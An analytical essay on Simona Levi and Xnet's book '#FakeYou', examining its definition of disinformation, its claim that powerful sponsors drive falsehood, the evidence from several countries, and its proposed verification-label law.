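# Simona Levi's book "#FakeYou" and its argument about disinformation

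## The book, its authors and its definition of disinformation

*#FakeYou: Fake news y desinformación* is a 2019 Spanish book about false information in public life and the measures that European institutions were then preparing against it. Simona Levi, a theatre director and activist, coordinated it with Xnet, a digital-rights group in Barcelona. She and her co-authors argue that harmful disinformation is an industry that governments, political parties, large media companies and corporations fund. In their view, laws that police ordinary internet users therefore do not address the cause, and they restrict the free expression that people need to expose official lies.

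### Authors, versions and funding

Levi has worked on rights and democracy in the digital age since 2006, according to the publisher's biography for *Fake You* (2024), the English version of the book. She founded Xnet and 15MpaRato, a citizens' group that promoted the court case over the Spanish bank Bankia and exposed the "black card" scandal. The biography credits that work with the conviction of 65 politicians and bankers. She has also advised the Spanish and Catalan governments, including on a Charter for Digital Rights.

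The first public version of *#FakeYou* is a draft dated 14 March 2019, which Xnet released without page design, inviting readers to email corrections. Its listed authors are Levi, Robert Guixaró and five students from a postgraduate technopolitics course that Levi directed with Cristina Ribas at Pompeu Fabra University. Guillem Martínez wrote the chapter on the history of propaganda. Other contributors include Mariluz Congosto, a specialist in Twitter data, and the Mexican researcher Alberto Escorcia.

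The publisher Rayo Verde (Raig Verd in Catalan) then brought out the 224-page book in Spanish and Catalan. The description of Levi's *#FakeYou* adds Emanuele Cozzo and Luce Prignano to the earlier list of contributors and credits Congosto with illustrations. Corrections may also have changed the wording, so sentences from the draft may not appear unchanged in the book. Xnet published the English update itself on 23 July 2024. It has only 104 pages and gives much more room to a compulsory label for institutional and paid communication.

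Xnet declares on the draft's title page a Barcelona City Council grant, which paid for the corrections, and a collaboration with the Andrew Wainwright Reform Trust, a British organisation. The page gives no sums. A public authority helped pay for a text that names governments among the chief producers of disinformation. The authors disclose this funding, as they want others to do.

### The European policy that provoked it

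The European Union developed a policy on disinformation during 2018. In March, the European Commission published an expert group's report, *A multi-dimensional approach to disinformation* (2018). A Code of Practice for online platforms and advertisers followed. On 5 December, the Commission published its *Plan de Acción contra la desinformación* (2018), before the European Parliament elections due the next May.

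Levi and colleagues object mainly to the Commission's choice of targets. In their reading, the Commission concentrated on those who carry disinformation (platforms, media, users) and had few concrete measures for those who sponsor it. Facebook, Google and YouTube signed the Code. Advertising associations joined, but individual advertisers did not. The Code made no demands on political parties, governments or corporations other than online platforms. Levi and colleagues also expected private censorship, because the Commission wanted the platforms to lead the response. They cite the Sounding Board, a panel consulted on the Code, which complained that no third party could assess whether the signatories complied.

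Some of this criticism applies to the Code but not to the experts who proposed it. The European Commission's expert group had also called on newspapers, broadcasters, journalists and the advertising industry to commit themselves, so the scope was narrowed later. Levi and her co-authors concede that the group's other proposals, such as media literacy and research, do no harm in themselves, but call them cosmetic.

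The immediate provocation was a talk on disinformation and the coming elections that Ramón Luis Valcárcel gave at the European Parliament's Barcelona office on 25 February 2019, while Levi and her colleagues were finishing the draft. Valcárcel was a vice-president of the Parliament and a member of Spain's conservative Partido Popular (PP). A screenshot of him speaking illustrates Xnet's English presentation of its report, which appeared on openDemocracy as *#FakeYou*. In the draft, Levi and her colleagues say he concluded "something like" that, for the public's own good, the answer to disinformation is to "regulate" freedom of expression, by consensus, of course. This is their sarcastic paraphrase, not a quotation. They link to a video of the event and complain that it leaves out the questions activists asked at the end.

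In the PP's April 2018 press release *González Pons pide a la UE que legisle para poner límites* (2018), however, his party's spokesman in the Parliament, Esteban González Pons, called on the EU to pass rules limiting the spread of lies on the internet. This makes the paraphrase less far-fetched, but limiting lies online is still narrower than regulating free expression. The UPF Barcelona School of Management's own notice, *#FAKEYOU, the report on fake news from the Postgraduate Course in Technopolitics* (2019), describes the whole text as a reply to such proposals by senior EU officials.

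### A royal proclamation and a history of propaganda

Before the table of contents, Levi and colleagues reprint a proclamation that Charles II of England issued in 1672. It forbade his subjects to spread false news and, in the same sentence, to "intermeddle with the Affairs of State and Government". Anyone who merely heard such talk, for instance in a coffee-house, had 24 hours to report it. Levi and colleagues add no commentary, but the pages that follow make it clear enough that the proclamation is there to show that rulers complained about false news long before the internet and used the complaint as a reason to silence talk about themselves. The proclamation is weak evidence about 2018, because the Commission's expert group advised against every form of censorship, public or private.

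In his chapter, Martínez traces the same point back to the Neolithic. He supposes that a shared religious belief persuaded people to haul gigantic slabs to Göbekli Tepe, in southern Turkey, and suggests that this may be the oldest surviving trace of propaganda. He then discusses the Trojan horse, the Inquisition, Benjamin Franklin's revolutionary prints, First World War posters and Joseph Goebbels. Goebbels promoted a cheap radio set for German homes and, according to Martínez, found that propaganda spreads better through light entertainment than through news bulletins.

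The chapter supports the claim that mass deception is older than the internet. It cannot support the stronger claim that the powerful have always been the main source of it, because Martínez defines propaganda as the output of a state, or of a group able or willing to become one. A history built on that definition includes only powerful liars and leaves out village rumour and penny pamphleteers.

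### The dispute over the word

The Commission's expert group had 39 members, from universities, newsrooms, broadcasters, platforms, fact-checking organisations and civil society. They avoided the term "fake news", partly because politicians had used it to dismiss coverage they disliked. They defined disinformation as false, inaccurate or misleading information designed, presented and promoted "to intentionally cause public harm ...". They excluded misinformation, meaning misleading or inaccurate information "shared by people who do not recognize it as such". They also excluded satire, and illegal content such as defamation, which other laws already cover.

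Under this definition, a teenager who invents election stories for advertising money spreads disinformation even if he means no harm, but a newspaper that prints a false claim because no one checked it does not. Read literally, the words "for profit" might also cover the newspaper, since it is a business, but the experts clearly did not mean that, because they classed reporters' honest mistakes as relatively low-risk.

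That October, three civil-liberties organisations, Access Now, Liberties and European Digital Rights (EDRi), criticised the definition in *Informing the “disinformation” debate* (2018). Xnet is a member of the EDRi network. The three organisations thought "all forms" of false information was too broad. They wanted information to count only if it was false, inaccurate and misleading, whereas the experts had written "or". They also wanted the definition to exclude illegal content offline as well as online, and saw its need for a special exception for satire as a sign that it was weak. Most importantly, they argued that profit was a risky criterion and that restricting lawful activity "on the basis of intention rather than impact is clearly unwise".

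They then rewrote the sentence. The Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe's *Informing the disinformation debate* gives a clean text of the result, which defines disinformation as false, inaccurate and misleading information that people promote intentionally in ways that cause "demonstrable and significant public harm". The new version drops profit and requires actual harm. It keeps the word "intentionally", but it is unclear whether the speaker must intend the harm or only the promotion.

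Levi and colleagues quote this alternative in Spanish, but their version mistakenly keeps "all forms" and "for profit", which the three organisations had struck out. They then object that such definitions miss politicians who lie for votes or public support instead of money. This objection has little force against the organisations' actual wording, which does not mention profit.

Their main objection, which does not depend on the slip, is that a test of intent excuses those who do most of the damage. A large newspaper or a party that gets things wrong through habitual carelessness can plead good faith and no longer count as part of the problem, even though its errors reach at least as many people as a deliberate lie. They want systematic malpractice to be corrected in the same way as intentional falsehood. They also suspect that media companies and institutional lobbies had too much influence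 in the expert group and used the intent test to exempt themselves.

The evidence for that suspicion is mixed. The executive summary of the expert report lists the media among the actors who drive disinformation. The matching list in the body of the report, the one Levi and her co-authors quote, leaves them out. Both lists include state and non-state political actors. The charge that the experts excluded governments and parties from their account of the problem therefore goes too far, though it is fairer when applied to remedies.

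The draft is also inconsistent about the distinction it attacks. In one passage the authors call the separation between misinformation and disinformation fictitious, unsupported by empirical data, and itself a piece of fake news. A few pages later they "absolutely" agree with it, adding only that most of the content that damages the public's right to truthful information is "not intentionally erroneous". The second position is the defensible one, since a person can believe that liars differ from careless people and still think the law should deal with both. But it relies on the distinction to claim that most of the damage is unintentional, and the authors give no figure for "most".

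#FakeYou's definition of disinformation includes inaccurate or misleading information as well as false information, the "fake news" of the title, a term Levi and her co-authors keep because everyone recognises it. They regard most disinformation as a regrettable but natural part of how people use free speech, and would leave it alone. They would fight the kind that they write causes massive and significant public harm, which arises when the great media, political and economic monopolies invest resources in creating disinformation and spreading it, online or offline.

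### What happens when intent drops out

Suppose a party's press office sends out a false crime figure and a national broadcaster repeats it without checking. To call this disinformation under the expert group's definition, someone has to establish what the press office knew or wanted. The broadcaster can say it trusted its source, and that may well be true. The audience hears the same false figure either way. A definition based on size, money and harm avoids guessing at states of mind. MediaWell's *Defining "Disinformation"* (2019), a review of the scholarship, found that academics mostly distinguished disinformation from misinformation by intent, but that intent is so hard to establish that it may be best to discuss the two together.

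The book's definition does not protect honest mistakes. ERGA's *Notions of Disinformation and Related Concepts*, a report by the European group of audiovisual regulators, warns that overly broad definitions threaten free expression and can lead people to censor themselves. It lists a specific intention among the elements that a common definition should have. An editor who faces penalties for any widely read error has a reason to drop a story about a minister that is probably true but hard to prove, which is the sort of story Levi wants published. To address this, her co-authors would judge large publishers by whether they took care to check, applying the test when payment is involved, so the protection would depend heavily on how the law measured care.

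EDRi and its partners kept more emphasis on intent. Their sequel, *Informing the Disinfo Debate* (Pírková, Lukáš and colleagues, 2021), supports a definition that requires people to spread false information intentionally in order to cause serious social harm. They thank Xnet for its insights, but this does not necessarily mean that Xnet agreed.

In guidance of May 2021, the Commission moved part of the way towards judging a message by its effect. It encouraged companies that had signed up to the Code to widen their view of "disinformation" to include misinformation where manipulation causes significant public harm (Galantino, 2023). Galantino sees in this an ever-expanding range of speech that the Commission wants to regulate. The guidance did not extend the policy to parties or newspapers. Loosening the intent test therefore does not by itself produce the result Levi wants, and could even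 lead to more policing of ordinary users. Her definition protects them by covering only powerful speakers who spend money.

The Commission's narrower definition, as VanKooten (2026) cites it, still depends on economic gain or the intention to deceive. *Defining Disinformation across EU and VLOP Policies* (2024), from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), expresses doubt that a fixed definition for every setting is feasible, or even desirable.

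The verb "invest" is also ambiguous. It could mean paying for something one knows to be false, in which case the definition again depends on intent and excludes the careless newspaper. It could also mean paying for content that turns out to be false, in which case every large newsroom invests in disinformation whenever it gets something wrong. The authors' remarks on unintentional malpractice point to the broader reading, while their references to an industry suggest the narrower one.

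The definition also contains a factual claim. Levi and her co-authors hold that ordinary people lack the means to reach a mass audience with a falsehood, and that falsehoods have a massive impact when somebody invests in spreading them. If an unpaid rumour about a miracle cure spread across a country through family chat groups, it would be a counterexample, and the definition would not cover it.

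## The claim that powerful investors drive disinformation

Levi and her co-authors define harmful disinformation by the investment behind it, so they have to show that powerful investors really do pay for it. In the draft, Levi and colleagues give the reasoning in an executive summary and the evidence in a chapter on the "great producers" of fake news. Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

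1. People of every kind pass on falsehoods, because everyone enjoys information that supports what they already believe.
2. A falsehood does serious public harm only when it reaches people on a mass scale.
3. Reaching people on that scale takes money or public office.
4. Only governments, political parties, large media companies, corporations and celebrities have enough of either.
5. They are therefore the cause that the law should address.

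According to the draft, ordinary people's hoaxes have little impact because they lack the means to spread them, not because they are good people. The year after the book came out, Levi and Carles conceded in *¿Contra la desinformación?* that people's use of free expression is far from perfect, but wrote that all paths to the origin of systematic disinformation lead to political parties and their networks of interest and influence.

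The draft sorts those responsible for disinformation into two groups. The first, the producers and investors, consists of governments and parties, which pay to make and spread falsehoods, as well as large media, corporations and celebrities. The second consists of the businesses that sell them reach. These are online platforms, which depend on advertising, and political communication firms, which run bots.

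### The United States, Mexico and Brazil

The American case begins with BuzzFeed News' *Viral fake election news outperformed real news on Facebook*, which compared the 20 most successful false election stories on Facebook in the last three months of the 2016 campaign with the 20 most successful election stories from 19 major news sites. The false stories drew 8,711,000 shares, reactions and comments, and the others 7,367,000. The reporters warned that engagement is not the same as traffic, and that the big sites probably had more visitors. Facebook replied that top stories are a tiny fraction of what circulates. The comparison therefore shows that a single hoax could draw more engagement than a single news story, but not that hoaxes drew more engagement than news overall.

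#FakeYou adds that young people in a Macedonian town made many of these stories. In the count, two of the top ten came from Macedonian sites and together had about 630,000 engagements. Four others came from a single site, Ending the Fed, and had nearly three million.

They then turn to Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that used the data of 87 million Facebook users to profile American voters. Their account comes from a conversation with David Carroll, an American professor who went to court in Britain to see what data the firm held on him, and Bernd Fix, a veteran German hacker. According to this account, the firm "apparently" succeeded in influencing the result. Yet a few pages earlier, the draft calls the studies of fake news and voting inconclusive and cites an estimate by the economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow that a false story would have needed as much effect as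 36 television advertisements to change how people voted.

Later findings support the book's more cautious passages. When the British Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, closed her investigation of Cambridge Analytica in October 2020, she reported that the firm had mostly used well-known methods and commonly available technology, and that some of its own staff doubted the accuracy of its results. The best defence of the book's argument is that a political campaign still paid for the service, whether or not it worked. This gives reasonable support to the claim that an industry exists, but less to the second step of the argument, which is about harm.

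The main witness for Mexico is Carlos Merlo, a young businessman who sold disinformation services. He told BuzzFeed News that he had 4,000 fake blogs, each with its own writers, and bots that could create a trending topic or bury a story in two hours. The activist Alberto Escorcia counted at least 100 trending topics that bots had manufactured during the 2018 presidential campaign, compared with 17 in the previous election. An anonymous writer told *El País* that communication agencies working for candidates had paid him to invent news. Merlo had a commercial motive to exaggerate, and the winner's margin was wide, so none of this shows an effect on the result. But in all three accounts, candidates were buying disinformation through intermediaries.

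Merlo also said that a basic online promotion package cost a twentieth as much as T-shirts and mugs. This seems to conflict with a heading in the 2024 English update, where Levi and colleagues describe disinformation as "An industrial-scale set-up, affordable only for a few". If Merlo was right about his prices, a small business could afford the basic package, though presumably not the 4,000 blogs.

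The Brazilian case concerns WhatsApp, which 76% of the country's mobile phone users had. Agência Lupa, a Brazilian fact-checking organisation, examined 50 of the images shared most on it during the first round of the 2018 election and found four to be true. The other 46 included real images used out of context and images that could not be verified. *Folha de S.Paulo* reported that large companies had financed about $3 million of mass messaging for Jair Bolsonaro, and it published payment receipts and other documents as evidence. Brazilian law did not allow such financing. When the draft came out, the complaint had caused a scandal in the press but had led to nothing in court. *Folha*'s documents are the best evidence in the three foreign cases because they connect named payers to a service, though they do not show that those payers commissioned the 46 images.

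### Spain: the spending requests and the follower audit

Levi and her students did their own research on how much public money Spanish parties spent on communication, including any automated accounts, in the general election of 26 June 2016. Parties with seats in the Spanish parliament get most of their funding from public money. The group checked the parties' websites and the reports of the Court of Audit, which examines party finances. Both sources listed only a single total under "Communication", with no suppliers or services.

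The group telephoned and emailed the court and each party to ask for details, but all of them refused, citing data-protection law. When the names of some supplier companies became public in a row over election spending that the parties had failed to justify, the group contacted those companies too but got no answer. Levi later called the refusals "both surreal and legally wrong" in Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *The fight against disinformation* (2021), arguing that data protection is no excuse for hiding what happens to public money.

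The refusals support a complaint about secrecy and the group's resulting demand that parties publish itemised spending. They are not evidence that the parties bought disinformation, because a total for communication could cover posters and leaflets as easily as bots.

Because the group could not get the invoices, it examined the parties' Twitter followers, which were public. It tracked the growth in follower numbers before the campaign and ran the official accounts of the PP, the Socialists, Ciudadanos and Podemos through Twitter Audit, a web service that estimates how many followers are fake. According to the draft, every account showed signs of a considerable number of fakes, up to 25% in some cases. In her 2021 article, Levi gives "more than 30 per cent" for the same exercise and does not explain the higher figure. As evidence that such tools are reliable, the draft cites research on Botometer,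 a different program, and it gives no error rate for Twitter Audit.

The timing of the follows is better evidence. The blog TwitterBots charted the followers of 20 party and candidate accounts from 2012 to 2016, and its graphs showed batches of followers whose accounts were created within the same few days, sometimes on a single day. Real supporters do not normally arrive like that, so somebody probably bought these followers.

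The graphs cannot show who, if anyone, bought the followers. One seller told Levi's group that a million followers cost €3,500, or €4,200 if they were Spanish-speaking, and that the buyer needed only a Twitter account and a PayPal payment, with no proof of identity. The order could have come from a party press office, a candidate, a supporter or perhaps a rival hoping to embarrass the party. Some automated accounts also follow well-known people just to look normal.

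A fake follower also doesn't necessarily spread anything. The typical one in the draft has no photograph, few followers and often no tweets. It makes a party look more popular than it is, which is a fairly small deception. Levi came to much the same view. In 2021 she called inflated follower counts "anecdotal in the field of disinformation" and kept them as an example of how little control there is over Spanish institutions.

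Accounts that post would matter more. Drawing on Mariluz Congosto's work, the draft says these were once bots that tweeted in bursts around the clock, but are now false profiles that post at the hours a person would, mostly from mobile phones, and are sometimes run by paid people. Together they can push a hashtag into the trending list or drown out a real protest, and Escorcia adds that their operators then delete the messages. Levi and her co-authors did not measure how often Spanish parties pay for this. They call the use of bots in elections common practice and cite half a dozen publications in support, but one of these, by Congosto, is titled, in translation, "Neither with robots nor from Venezuela: how the Twitter campaign against Ciudadanos took shape".

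The part on the media suggests a stronger Spanish case than the follower audit does. Newspapers and broadcasters have lost advertising to Google and Facebook, and the draft says this has made them depend more on institutional advertising, the notices and campaigns that town halls, regions and the state pay to publish. It says some outlets ask the parties' communication directors directly for money. It cites a 2018 study by Álvarez Peralta and Franco, who found a correlation between income from institutional advertising and a submissive editorial line, including the publication of false information. Levi and her co-authors consider this worse than the bots because politicians are handing out the institutions' money at their discretion rather than spending their party's own.

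A correlation could also mean that governments reward newspapers that already agreed with them. This example at least includes a payer, a large outlet and a published falsehood, all of which the thesis requires, but the draft does not say how much was paid.

### Falsehoods that spread without a sponsor

The third step, that reaching many people requires money or political office, is the weakest, and the Macedonian sites are the obvious counterexample. Veles has about 55,000 people, and Subramanian reports that it was the registered home of at least 100 pro-Trump websites. One boy there left high school after making more than $150 in a month from Google's advertisements. In the BBC's *The city getting rich from fake news*, a 19-year-old told the reporter that nobody cared whether the stories were true; he usually copied them from right-wing American sites. These teenagers reached American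 voters without money or political office.

Later reporting gives the book's claim some support. OCCRP's *The Secret Players Behind Macedonia's Fake News Sites* found that a well-known media lawyer, Trajche Arsov, had launched the town's political news business. He worked with two prominent American partners for at least six months and employed American and British writers. *Macedonian fake news industry and the 2016 US election* treats this as somewhat in conflict with the older story of poor, apolitical young men. In Lead Stories' *From Macedonia With Facts* (2025), a fact-checker who went back to the country concluded that most of those involved were not so young and that some were highly professional. But the people he described also included a policeman and a trucker, and most of them simply wanted to make money. Arsov's operation was better organised than a schoolboy's, but it was run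 by a provincial lawyer with a few foreign freelancers rather than by a government or a corporation.

Levi and her co-authors would do better to point to their second group. Google paid the site owners and Facebook carried the stories. Facebook also promoted a false Ending the Fed story in its list of trending topics, although the site was only months old and probably had a tiny staff. On this view, a powerful company is involved in nearly every mass falsehood online, but as a carrier that profits from it rather than a sponsor that wants it told. A version of the thesis would then survive, but it would move the blame back towards the platforms, and #FakeYou criticises the European Commission for concentrating on those who carry disinformation.

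Bolsonaro's volunteers are harder to explain in this way. Supporters ran many of the WhatsApp groups. They told *El País* that nobody paid them and that they were answering lies about their candidate in the traditional media. Levi could reply that paid mass messaging may have supplied what the volunteers passed on, and *Folha*'s documents make that plausible. But the paid messages still needed willing people to spread them further, and WhatsApp neither charged those people nor put advertisements beside their messages.

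The largest body of evidence on this point comes from *The spread of true and false news online*, a study by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral that the draft praises as the most solid on the subject. It traced about 126,000 fact-checked stories that some three million people tweeted between 2006 and 2017. Users were 70% more likely to retweet a falsehood than a true story, even after the researchers allowed for the age, activity and following of the account that first posted it. People who spread falsehoods had fewer followers and were less often verified by Twitter than people who spread the truth. Bots sped up true and false stories equally, so the researchers attributed the difference to humans. Falsehoods also travelled from person to person in branching chains, without depending on one big broadcast.

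Levi and her co-authors cite the study by Vosoughi and colleagues for the claim that bots are mere tools, which human "organisations" use to spread their own content. That bots are tools can reasonably be inferred from the findings, but the book adds the part about organisations. The study discussed people who retweet and made no claim about anyone's intent.

They have two better replies. The first is that the study describes the people who passed stories on, and a party office could have invented a story that thousands of small accounts then shared without being paid. The second is scale. The top 1% of false chains reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, whereas the draft's threshold for a company with mass influence is an impact on more than 10% of the population, which in Spain means over four million. A rumour can have many separate chains, however, which limits this second reply. Filippo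 Menczer, a computer scientist who was not involved in the study, warned against underestimating the bots when Mother Jones' *Twitter Users Spread Fake News Farther and Faster Than the Truth* (2018) reported the results.

A later study gives further reason to doubt that an industry is behind the sharing. *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) examined a panel of Twitter accounts matched to American voter records during the 2020 election. In that panel, 2,107 people accounted for 80% of the fake news shared, and their posts reached 5.2% of the registered voters on the platform. Older people, women and Republicans were over-represented among them. They seemed to be retweeting persistently by hand, with no sign of automation.

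The supersharers have reach without being rich or holding office, which contradicts the third step. Levi can answer that they shared links to websites whose owners often earn money from the visits. Cutting off that income might leave the supersharers with less to share, but it would not affect falsehoods they made up themselves.

### Parties and foreign governments

The evidence supports the thesis better for political parties. The draft cites Samantha Bradshaw and Philip Howard of Oxford, who in 2017 found organised manipulation of social media in 28 countries. The state ran most of it under authoritarian governments, while parties and similar bodies ran most of it in democracies, and most of it targeted people at home. *Perfiles Falsos* (villamercedes.info, 2026) reports a later Oxford count, in which the number of countries had risen to 81. Parties or politicians were using the techniques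 in 61 of them, and clients had spent almost $60 million on private firms.

Some firms certainly sell disinformation. In *Victory for Hire* (Fossi, 2023), a reporter describes going undercover for an invented client who wanted to postpone an African election, for no stated reason, and finding firms ready to take the job without asking who he was. Still, a count of countries shows that the practice exists but gives little indication of what share of all falsehood parties produce. Sixty million dollars across 81 countries is also not much. Either most of the spending is hidden, as Levi would expect after her experience with the Court of Audit, or the service is cheap.

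Research on what politicians post provides the best support for the book but also complicates its argument. *When Do Parties Lie?* (Törnberg and Chueri, 2025) examined 32 million tweets by members of parliament in 26 countries and checked the links in them against ratings of source reliability. Elected politicians did spread misinformation, as Levi would predict. But the strongest predictor was membership of a radical-right populist party, and neither right-wing politics nor populism alone had the same effect. *Brief history of the disinformation age* likewise singles out the Alternative für Deutschland in Germany for large volumes of propaganda about immigrants and climate change. Work on Spain is thinner, such as an undergraduate thesis by Sanchez Vilanova that found differing degrees of disinformation in the official posts of six parties before the 2023 election.

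If power and money were the main cause, one would expect large governing parties to be the worst offenders everywhere, and they are not. Levi could reply that data on Twitter links miss the ways in which established parties mislead, such as selective statistics, press releases and friendly newspapers. That is plausible, and the book's Spanish material on institutional advertising also suggests it, but nobody has measured these practices on a comparable scale.

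The draft gives little attention to foreign operations. It mocks the "hypothetical and fearsome external enemy" in Ramón Luis Valcárcel's talk, and says there is no need to fantasise about distant Russia when politicians at home use the same methods. But the Russian campaigns were real. Facebook's security chief reported that 470 fake accounts, probably run from Russia, had spent about $100,000 on some 3,000 advertisements around the 2016 election. Most of these stirred up quarrels over subjects such as race, immigration and guns (Baines, 2022). In September 2024 the US Justice Department announced new indictments. *What Russia’s propaganda campaign tells us about the fight against disinformation* (Meyer, 2024) describes them as part of the department's pushback against Kremlin interference in that year's election. Prosecutors alleged that two employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT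 had channelled nearly $10 million to an American company that published videos by political commentators.

It is less clear how much such campaigns achieve. Eady and colleagues (2023) compared Americans' survey answers with the Russian posts they could have seen on Twitter in 2016. One per cent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and the researchers found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or votes. In Britain, at least six departments and agencies work on the threat without a shared view of its scale, according to CREST's *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information influence and interference*.

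Levi and her co-authors can fairly say that officials talk about Russia with more confidence than the evidence allows. They could also have used the Russian cases to support their own argument, since a foreign government that pays for advertisements and commentators is doing the same thing the book accuses domestic parties of doing.

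## A duty to verify in place of censorship, and its reception in Spain

If harmful disinformation is a paid business, a law can regulate the payments without regulating opinions. Levi and her co-authors call this approach "follow the money". The Commission's expert group had used the same phrase to mean stopping advertising from funding disinformation, but #FakeYou extends it to everyone who pays for reach, including political parties and governments. The proposal would require influential informers to check information before publishing it and show readers how they checked it, but it would not create a power to remove false statements.

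### The case against removal and official truth

Levi and colleagues object to removal because of the incentives it gives platforms. A company that faces a large fine for leaving up a false post, and nothing for deleting a true one, will delete when in doubt. Their example is Germany, where a law exposed platforms to fines of up to €50 million from January 2018. They write that platforms there deleted all kinds of content to avoid fines, but give no figures. They also describe the law as one against "false" content, when it dealt with content that was already criminal, such as incitement and defamation. Both kinds of law create an incentive to delete too much, but it would probably be stronger for falsehoods, since a moderator can recognise a death threat more easily than a wrong statistic.

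A French law of December 2018 lets a judge act against misleading claims spread deliberately, artificially and on a mass scale in the three months before an election. The Constitutional Council allowed this only where both the falsehood and the risk to the vote are manifest. Levi and her co-authors point out that the relevant chapter is titled "Propaganda", yet puts its main duties on online platforms and none on the traditional producers of propaganda.

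#FakeYou expresses distrust of an official arbiter because it would often have to judge statements about the state. The book cites a joint declaration by the freedom-of-expression representatives of the United Nations, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, and the American and African regional bodies. The declaration treats bans on vague categories such as "false news" as incompatible with international standards.

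But the same declaration allows platforms to restrict what users post, provided they follow clear rules, set in advance, that do not depend on ideology. Levi does not oppose all moderation either. In January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, changed its fact-checking and moderation policy and presented this as a commitment to free expression. Olivier (2025), in *Meta y la libertad de expresión*, pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg wanted the company to be less of an arbiter of truth, but its algorithms still determined which posts it amplified. On 9 January, Levi published an article on Zuckerberg, moderation and Trumpism, which appears in Xnet's *Freedom of expression and information vs fake news, propaganda and disinformation* under a title meaning "No, this is not freedom of expression". The title fits her distinction between a person who speaks and a company that profits from choosing whose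 speech to amplify. In December 2024, she had complained to Romeva (2024), in *Els governs aspiren a regular internet*, that governments want to regulate the internet but do not dare take on the big technology multinationals.

### Fact-checking by professionals and by users

Levi and her co-authors value fact-checkers but doubt that they can counter disinformation alone. A careful check takes longer than a hoax takes to spread, and the correction may never reach the people who saw the hoax. Many checkers also test whether a figure is right without asking why somebody chose it, so they miss cherry-picking, which the draft describes as the most widespread form of disinformation in large media. Levi and her co-authors particularly criticize Facebook's contracts with fact-checkers, which in Spain went to Maldito Bulo and Newtral, as a flagrant case of using fact-checking to improve a company's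 image.

#FakeYou also proposes that users check information. Its models are scientific peer review, Wikipedia and Reddit, where moderators keep a record of what they remove and other members can challenge them. The book says hoaxes disappear quickly on open sites like Reddit and persist in closed systems like WhatsApp. It cites no measurement for this, and Vosoughi and colleagues found that falsehoods spread very well on Twitter, which is also open.

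In 2025 Meta replaced its paid fact-checkers in the United States with notes written by users. This resembles the distributed checking that #FakeYou recommends, but the book recommends it alongside professional fact-checking and published algorithms.

In *Desinformación y legislación* (2021), Maldita.es, the foundation behind Maldito Bulo, describes its aim as giving citizens tools to avoid being fooled. Levi has much the same aim, but she would require publishers to supply the tools.

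### Who would have to verify, and when

In the draft, influential informers include governments, parties, large media, big brands, and companies whose activities affect more than 10% of the population. Levi and colleagues do not explain how to measure that effect. An electricity supplier, for example, may serve half the country but publish very little. Some of the foreign bills they review use thresholds that a regulator could measure. An Irish bill of 2017 covered platforms with 10,000 monthly visitors, which they note is the traffic of any medium-sized blog, while the American Honest Ads Act set the threshold at 50 million.

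The role of payment also varies. The executive summary makes verification compulsory when an influential informer pays or receives money to spread information. The recommendations make it compulsory for influential informers in general, and in any case whenever money changes hands. Only the second version covers an unsponsored news bulletin, which fits the book's complaint about careless newspapers but goes beyond regulating paid information.

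Ordinary people would keep their existing constitutional duty to check information and would face no new penalties for failing to do so. But under the draft, everyone, influential or not, would have to disclose payment for paid content or face sanctions. Because the authors set no minimum sum, the law would cover a parent who spent €20 promoting a post about a school closure. Disclosure is a light duty, but it does not fit well with the authors' promise to leave ordinary users alone.

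### What they would have to publish

An influential informer would have to list its sources beside each item and compare them with at least one alternative. It would also have to classify each source as direct observation or testimony, a convention such as GDP, an inference, or material prepared for publication, such as a poll or press dossier. It would have to explain why it left out other well-known figures, check whether quoted statements matched the data, and have an editor or several reviewers go over the writer's text.

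One of these rules is too broad as worded. Levi and colleagues write that influential informers can never count as sources. Governments are influential informers, so under this rule a newspaper could not rely on official unemployment figures. Levi and colleagues presumably meant that reporters should not copy a press release without checking it.

Paid content would also have to show who promoted it, how much they spent, how they chose the audience and where the advertiser was based. Companies that sell reach would keep a register of these details and send it to a regulator every month. Fines would be a fixed percentage of turnover.

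The draft would also penalise astroturfing, in which a sender hides a connection with the people who created a message or benefit from it. This would clearly cover a drug company that secretly ran a patients' group to praise its product. It is less clear whether the ban should cover nurses who campaigned anonymously for higher pay, since they too would benefit from their message. The draft allows exemptions from disclosure that would put someone at risk, but it does not include one in the astroturfing ban.

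Levi and her co-authors call the disclosure of party spending their most important measure. After the parties and the Court of Audit refused to itemise communication costs, they wanted every party, and every foundation linked to one, to publish the content and cost of each communication service all year round, including work by its own staff. They chose to put this rule in the transparency law 19/2013, which a simple majority can amend. The law on party financing was the more obvious place, but it is an organic law, so changing it requires an absolute majority in Congress (176 of 350 deputies). The lower threshold helps because the parties would be voting on their own secrecy.

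The same route might not work for the rest of the plan. Spain's Constitution allows only organic laws to develop fundamental rights, and a general duty to verify, backed by fines, affects the right to inform. Two later bills in this area in the Congreso de los Diputados were organic: the *Proposición de Ley Orgánica de garantía del derecho a la información veraz* (2024), which the small parties of the Mixed Group proposed, and the *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica reguladora del derecho de rectificación* (2026), a government bill on the right to have errors corrected.

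### The model law and its label

The year after the book appeared, Levi and Miriam Carles, a lawyer at Xnet, turned the recommendations into a model law, which they presented in the Catalan journal Revista IDEES. The law would apply to institutions, political parties and private bodies with a massive impact on the population, and to media businesses, celebrities and anyone else who pays or receives money to make information more visible.

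All of them would have to verify the truthfulness of what they publish and let the recipient verify it too. Truthfulness has the same meaning here as in Article 20 of the Spanish Constitution, where a publisher may turn out to be wrong but must first have compared the information with objective data. Levi and Carles cite Constitutional Court rulings under which a vague reference to unnamed sources does not meet this standard.

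The second duty takes the form of a verification label. Levi and Carles compare it to food labelling, where the producer has to state the ingredients because the shopper cannot analyse them. Whoever pays to spread the information and whoever accepts the payment would both be responsible for the label's accuracy, so neither could shift the blame to the other.

In an invented example, a party called Partido del Valle pays a news site for an article headlined "Burglaries up 40% under the new mayor". The mayor took office last April. Burglaries rose from 50 in January to March last year to 70 in the same months this year. The lines below combine the draft's list with the questions that Levi and Carles want answered on the label.

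| Line on the label | Entry |
|---|---|
| Main source | Press dossier from Partido del Valle, using police figures |
| Type of source | Material prepared for publication |
| Contrasting source | Police totals: 298 burglaries in the mayor's first 12 months, 310 in the 12 months before |
| Reason for leaving other figures out of the article | "January to March is the latest quarter" |
| Who checked it | One writer and one editor |
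| Who paid | Partido del Valle |
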